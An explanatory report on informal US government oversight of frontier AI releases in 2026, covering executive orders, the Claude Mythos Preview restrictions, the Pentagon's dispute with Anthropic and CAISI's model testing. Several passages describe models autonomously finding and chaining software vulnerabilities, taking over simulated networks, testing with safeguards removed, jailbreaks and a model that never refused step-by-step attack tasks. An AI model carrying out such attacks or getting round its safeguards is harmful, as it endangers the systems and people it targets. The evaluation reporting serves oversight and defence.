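# Informal government oversight of frontier AI releases

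## What informal oversight is and how it came about

Informal oversight of frontier AI is the influence that government officials exert, without a law written for that purpose, over the release of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials use requests, signed agreements and executive direction, and sometimes powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as export control. Since spring 2026, US officials have used these means to delay models, limit who could use them and, in June, take two of Anthropic's models offline. No federal law establishes a test that a model must pass before release, a procedure for applying the test, or a way for developers to appeal the result.

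Congress knows about the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members, lists required testing before release among their options. The same month, Bailey (2026) argued in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that officials were making policy deal by deal, with no reliable measure of the risk and no institution to apply one. That slightly overstates the lack of institutions, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. But those agreements give CAISI no power to hold a model back.

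### The stages of a release

Developers rarely release a frontier model to everyone at once. They first use it inside the company, for testing and for their own work. They may then open it to selected outside organisations, which are called trusted partners if the government has chosen or approved them. The public gets access last, if at all, and may first hear of a model well after outsiders have begun to work with it. For example, Anthropic's partners had already used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. OpenAI also began with a limited group when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Urwin (2026), in *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

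How much control anyone keeps over a model after release depends on whether the developer publishes its weights, the numbers fixed in training that turn an input into an output. If the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can instead keep the weights and serve the model over the internet. Customers then send text to machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and receive only the output. Anthropic served Mythos Preview this way, and selected customers of Amazon's cloud could use it from April 7, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A developer can comply with a request to withdraw a served model by closing accounts or switching off access.

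Security officials became involved in these decisions because of the models' cyber capabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, explained on a podcast in April that a model that codes better finds more bugs, and therefore more vulnerabilities, and can combine several of them into a working attack. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of scaremongering, but said that this time the danger was "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Federal agencies therefore wanted both to keep such a model away from hostile users and to have it themselves, and in April these aims conflicted.

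### What each instrument binds

The means at officials' disposal differ in legal force. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | The agencies Congress names, prosecutors and courts; sometimes private plaintiffs | None on model releases; the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lends powers |
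| Regulation | Companies and people within its terms, and the agency that issued it | The issuing agency, subject to review in court | Export Administration Regulations |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute gives the President power over them | The President, through agency heads | Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 |
| Signed agreement | The parties, as far as the terms go | The parties, if the terms provide a remedy; otherwise nobody | CAISI's testing agreements |
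| Request | Nobody | Nobody | The request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |

The form of a government action does not always show how binding it is. The Commerce Department's directive of June 12, which barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was a letter to a single company, but it drew on export-control law and so had far more force than a request. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, looks weightier than a letter but places no obligations on developers. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing and gives no one an enforceable right under it. A developer that gave officials early access therefore could not sue under the order itself if those officials broke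 the order's promise of confidentiality.

Whether a request is legally binding is also a poor guide to whether a company will comply. A company may follow a request it could lawfully refuse, because the government making it also buys the company's products, regulates its exports or is fighting it in court.

### From voluntary commitments to a reporting duty and back

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights against theft and to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. The White House fact sheet listing these commitments, *Voluntary Commitments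 from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets no penalty for breaking them and gives officials no part in deciding whether a tested model is fit for release.

On October 30, 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which borrowed a statute to get further. The statute was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. The companies had to describe:

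- their current and planned training, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

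This was a duty to inform, so a company whose tests went badly had to tell the government but could still release the model. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticised even this duty because the order took its testing and reporting powers from a defence law, although it was concerned largely with broad social harms.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). It had lasted less than fifteen months, and his signature alone was enough to end it. Trump then ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development and, at the end of 2025, signed an order against states that kept their own AI rules. When a model first frightened senior officials, the federal government had no reporting rule to apply to it.

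### Claude Mythos Preview

That model came from Anthropic, which was in open dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts it out of Pentagon contracts. A federal judge blocked Trump's instruction in March, but the Pentagon's label stayed in place during the litigation.

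On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and announced that the company would not offer it to the public. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the error. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering.

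Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to search their own systems for flaws. The company wrote that general release of models in this class would have to wait for safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

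Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. The best reply came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up over earlier models, with a significant gain on multi-step attacks. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles and, in 3 of 10 attempts, took over an entire simulated corporate network in a 32-step exercise that no model had finished before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is strong evidence about poorly guarded companies but much weaker evidence about well guarded ones.

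In later tests the AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. A review before release can therefore become outdated when a company updates a model under the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the version of Mythos Preview that had caused the alarm. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had predicted in April that other companies would catch up within months, and that Chinese models with published weights would follow a year to a year and a half later. Holding back one company's model therefore gives some time for repairs, but perhaps not much.

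About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the safety of their models, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that Vance, until then a champion of deregulation, had grown worried after a White House briefing on Mythos.

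On April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury and urged them to attend to their cyber defences. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, but argues that such a warning can still have legal consequences. If one of the banks later suffers a breach, shareholders or regulators may ask why it did not act on what its chief executive heard, and no document will show what that was. No court has yet ruled on the question.

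Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with US officials, but it presents the restricted release as the company's own decision and ties wider release to better safeguards, with no mention of official approval. Both accounts could be partly true, but under Hassett's, the government already had a say over the release date through a private understanding.

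Meanwhile, the Treasury and Commerce departments sought access to the model, and the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that it was looking into the matter. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official complained that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, while another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's products. Press reports named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as leader of the response. Cairncross gave no direct answer when asked on April 15 whether Mythos Preview should go to more users. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would normally help utilities and other operators prepare, had lost staff and funding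 and had waited more than a year for the Senate to confirm a director.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on April 17. Before the meeting, an official told Boak and O'Brien that any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 29 White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's label.

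That same evening another official confirmed that the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported that one reason was officials' fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still talking with the government about bringing others in. If the Journal's account is right, officials were protecting the government's own access as well as the public. No law obliged Anthropic to wait. On June 2 it added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, well over the 70 or so that officials had opposed. It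 is hard to tell how much of the five weeks in between was due to the objection.

By then the White House was trying to put its dealings with developers in writing. It invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary review on May 21. Trump canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, after what *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a few last-minute calls, and signed a revised order on June 2. Officials completed the review framework under that order in August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

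### Timeline, April to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Vance and Bessent question the heads of AI and security companies about model security. |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners. |
| April 7 | Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs in private. |
| April 10 | Hassett says Anthropic agreed to hold back public release. |
| April 17 | Amodei meets officials at the White House. |
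| April 29 | An official confirms White House opposition to wider Mythos access. |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of an order on voluntary review. |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409. |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations. |
| Early June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models. |
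| August | Officials finalize the review framework and do not publish it. |
| September 29 | Trump and six company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment. |
| October 4 | The administration announces the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force under the Director of National Intelligence. |
| October 6 | Anthropic announces three tiers of access to its cyber capabilities for security professionals. |
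| Early December | Congress has still passed no law on who may review, delay or withdraw a frontier model. |

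## Which agencies have a say and what the law lets them do

No US agency can, on its own authority, examine a frontier model, find it dangerous and stop its release. The National Security Agency (NSA) has deep expertise in cyberattacks but no power over developers. CAISI tests only the models that developers agree to share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, can require licences only for exports. Other offices advise the President, coordinate the agencies or buy the models.

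| Body | Legal origin | Part in release decisions | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 | Led the response to Mythos Preview; advises on the June order's review framework | No, it can only ask |
| NSA | Presidential memorandum of 1952; part of the Pentagon | Its director decides which models fall under the June order | No |
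| CISA | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 | Helps design the framework; helps agencies and utilities get defensive tools | No; its binding directives cover only civilian federal agencies |
| Treasury | Act of 1789; sanctions powers come from emergency law | Helps design the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Yes, through sanctions, if a foreign country or national has an interest in the transaction |
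| Commerce Secretary and BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for export licensing | Can demand a licence before a company exports controlled technology | Yes, for exports |
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision, with no statute of its own; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Tests models under agreements with developers | No |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Act of 1976 | Advises the President on technology policy | No |
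| Pentagon | National Security Act of 1947, as amended in 1949 | Buys models and negotiates how it may use them | In part, through defence orders and by excluding suppliers from its work |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 | No role in the June order; leads the Super Intelligence Force | No |

### Judging, testing and licensing

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold. The text in the Federal Register requires the director to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. It does not require the director to consult the Commerce Secretary, whose department employs the government's civilian testers and export-licensing staff. Commerce does advise on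 the wider process through the head of NIST.

Both the NSA and CAISI need a developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model. The Commerce Department set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, and a future Secretary could close it without asking Congress. OpenAI said in July that it supported federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Intelligence agencies want a larger part in this testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Which agency does the testing matters to developers because a civilian laboratory can publish far more about its methods than an intelligence agency can.

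The order sets no penalty for releasing a model that the NSA considers too dangerous, so the agency would have to persuade the developer to wait or persuade another part of government to act. BIS is the obvious candidate, since it can tell a single company in a confidential letter that it now needs an export licence. It can send that letter without a finding by the NSA or CAISI. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the June 12 directive cited a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two Anthropic models made possible. Lawyers also dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export at all.

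The President can order these offices to work together, and the National Cyber Director's job is largely to make sure they do. But to compel a developer, officials need an existing law that authorizes it, because an executive order alone is not enough.

### The Defense Production Act

One such law is the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duty. Its best-known power lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders.

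Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the Act at a meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon put its Claude models to "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

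Hegseth chose the first course, so the case never tested the second. The Act's wording gives the government some room to argue that it can make a company sell a product it already offers, but much less to argue that it can make the company drop its conditions of sale or retrain a model that refuses certain requests.

The Act has a more basic drawback for someone who wants to delay a release, because its priority orders direct goods to the government but do not ban their sale to anyone else. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. An official could try to use that power to reserve scarce computing capacity for federal users. Computing capacity for those users was reportedly one of the White House's concerns about Mythos Preview in April. Even if a court accepted this use of the power, the allocation would ration access to a model without determining whether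 the model was safe to release. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 comes closer to giving the President power over releases. A President who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can use the law to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury runs most US sanctions under this law.

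IEEPA suits a model served over the internet better than export law does in one respect. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, so officials would not have to show that a customer abroad had received the underlying technology. But IEEPA would not let them stop an American company from serving American customers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the letter BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company overnight.

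IEEPA also has an exception that export-control law lacks. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and later widened, bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. According to the Harvard essay, Claude Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials too. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued over the June 12 directive, has already made this argument in court.

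A weakness in that argument is that the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists, whereas a model composes its answer after the user asks for it. The weights do exist beforehand, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A developer that published its weights would probably have a better claim to the exemption. That is awkward for the government, because published weights are also harder to withdraw than a hosted model.

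Executive Order 13873, an emergency order from 2019, is a poor fit for a US company selling a US model to customers across the world. It deals with foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. It was designed for technology coming into the United States, and agencies using it are meant to identify particular countries or people as adversaries.

### Excluding a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

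The government can also use its position as a customer. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Supply-chain law also lets officials keep a company's products out of the work other contractors do for the government. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in March 2026. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not the release of a new model, but it is the clearest example so far of what the government can do to a developer that turns it down.

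Relations had been good until then. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to remove all its restrictions on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the one on autonomous weapons, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, and the one on surveillance, because it thought existing law was unprepared for it. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

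On February 27, shortly before the deadline, Trump posted the instruction to drop Anthropic. About an hour later, Hegseth went beyond the supply-chain label in a post forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, dated three days after the two posts. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that new data might make the model worse over time. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations, had questioned one use of Claude during active operations, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

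Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It added that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the department and outside cloud companies test the security of each replacement before anyone uses it in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting at which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Pentagon called to ask.

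Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts on March 9. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | A person |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
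| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that Anthropic did not meet the first definition, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps and had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no hearing beforehand. Her August ruling made the provisional block from March permanent. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded the powers of the office by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

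The second designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend it, and the court upheld it in September. The majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad intent and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear that the company might train in more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

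The difference in wording explains much of this, but the courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The timing gives that view some support, since Hegseth had tied the deadline to the contract terms. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. And on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have been so eager to sign, so Lin's account of the motive is more convincing.

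The September ruling could affect many developers besides Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and by treating this as a possible form of manipulation, the court leaves the Pentagon wide discretion over which companies to exclude. OpenAI said in July that its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The two companies' terms may differ in detail, but the restrictions alone don't easily explain why only Anthropic was deemed a supply-chain risk.

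Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October 20 brief that a company cannot promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also objected that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before formally making it and had found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

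Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

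Unless that happens, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may have to trace and report where they use Anthropic's products. Other federal agencies and private customers can still buy from the company, as can defence contractors for business unrelated to their Pentagon work.

Exclusion therefore does not stop a developer from releasing a model, but it can make defiance expensive. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while the second designation was in force. It told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Officials have kept using supply-chain law since then. In December, Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain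 Diligence*, cited new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that supply-chain law was becoming a more important tool.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026, five days after the White House accord with AI companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission who became Director of National Intelligence on August 3. His appointment gives the intelligence community a leading role in AI policy. An executive order on model review four months earlier did not mention the Director of National Intelligence.

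The Force has three vice chairs, according to the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and formerly a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Hindustan Times lists neither the Commerce Secretary nor the director of the NSA, but its list may be incomplete. If both are absent, the Force lacks the official who can require an export licence and the official who decides which models the June order covers.

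The Force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to deliver a report, so the deadline is February 1, 2027, if the count began with the announcement. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its charter, the Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

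The White House has published few details, but nothing in the reported charter lets the Force test a model, demand documents or delay a release. Its task is to coordinate and recommend. Some members have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and Hegseth can exclude suppliers. Membership does not extend these powers, which predate the Force.

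Clayton expects rules for AI to grow out of dialogue with the companies, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Unlike the Force, both of those bodies can issue binding rules and punish firms that break them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorized the plan. If the Force recommends that companies be required to report security breaches, someone with legal authority will have to impose the requirement. For a general rule covering all frontier developers, that would most likely be Congress.

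## Government testing under voluntary agreements

CAISI is the main federal office for testing frontier models, but it can test unreleased ones only with their developers' permission. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, and signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

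In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it its present purpose, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's work changed less than the rhetoric about it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to compare American models with foreign ones and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is an odd task for a body that also examines American models for dangers.

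On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

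The office was in some disarray. In April the White House had removed the office's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Later in May the Commerce Department took a section about the three new agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain these events in an August letter (Khanna, 2026).

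The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It probably did so around September 30, when NIST revised its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". The evaluations from the summer carry the name CAISI.

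### How a test runs

A test begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model. For example, CAISI tested several American models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) to compare them with the Chinese model. It reached the American models through cloud services, much as a customer would, so it did not need their weights.

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the ones customers get. Developers usually protect a hosted model by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The tested versions had the filters turned off but kept the trained refusals. According to NIST, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

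A model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that can't write it. Because the trained refusals were still active, CAISI's figures may understate what someone could get out of a model after finding an effective way around its safeguards (a jailbreak).

CAISI's staff then give the model tasks to complete. In the cyber tests, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps until it succeeds or uses up a fixed budget. Evaluators from other agencies may participate, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

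The time CAISI takes to test a model varies considerably. It published its report on GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release, but needed only a week for preliminary results on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model at the centre of the June dispute only days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline. NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions no minimum testing period, so a test before release can last only as long as the developer is willing to wait.

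The developer receives the findings and may change the model in response. Other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The public learns the findings if CAISI publishes them or the developer mentions them in a system card, the document on testing and risks that companies usually release with a model.

A developer that disagrees with the findings can dispute them with the testers or release the model unchanged. A good result does not protect the developer, because no other department has to accept it. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to take Anthropic's models offline, even though CAISI belongs to the department that made the decision.

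### Two published evaluations

CAISI's most detailed recent reports are about Chinese models, whose developers often publish the weights. CAISI can download the weights and run the models on its own servers without needing the developers' consent.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. CAISI's main cyber test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses.

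CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult security puzzles, and PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a working tool in another programming language.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive Diamond (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |

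To put all models on one scale, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI scales the results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance at some task would therefore have about a 91 percent chance if it gained 400 points.

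On this scale, GLM-5.2 had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The single figure hides differences between kinds of task. For example, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are within the margin of error of each other on the puzzles, but Mythos Preview is far better at building attacks, which is probably the more worrying skill.

An outside examiner can use a private test to check a developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test whose problems no developer could have trained on. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

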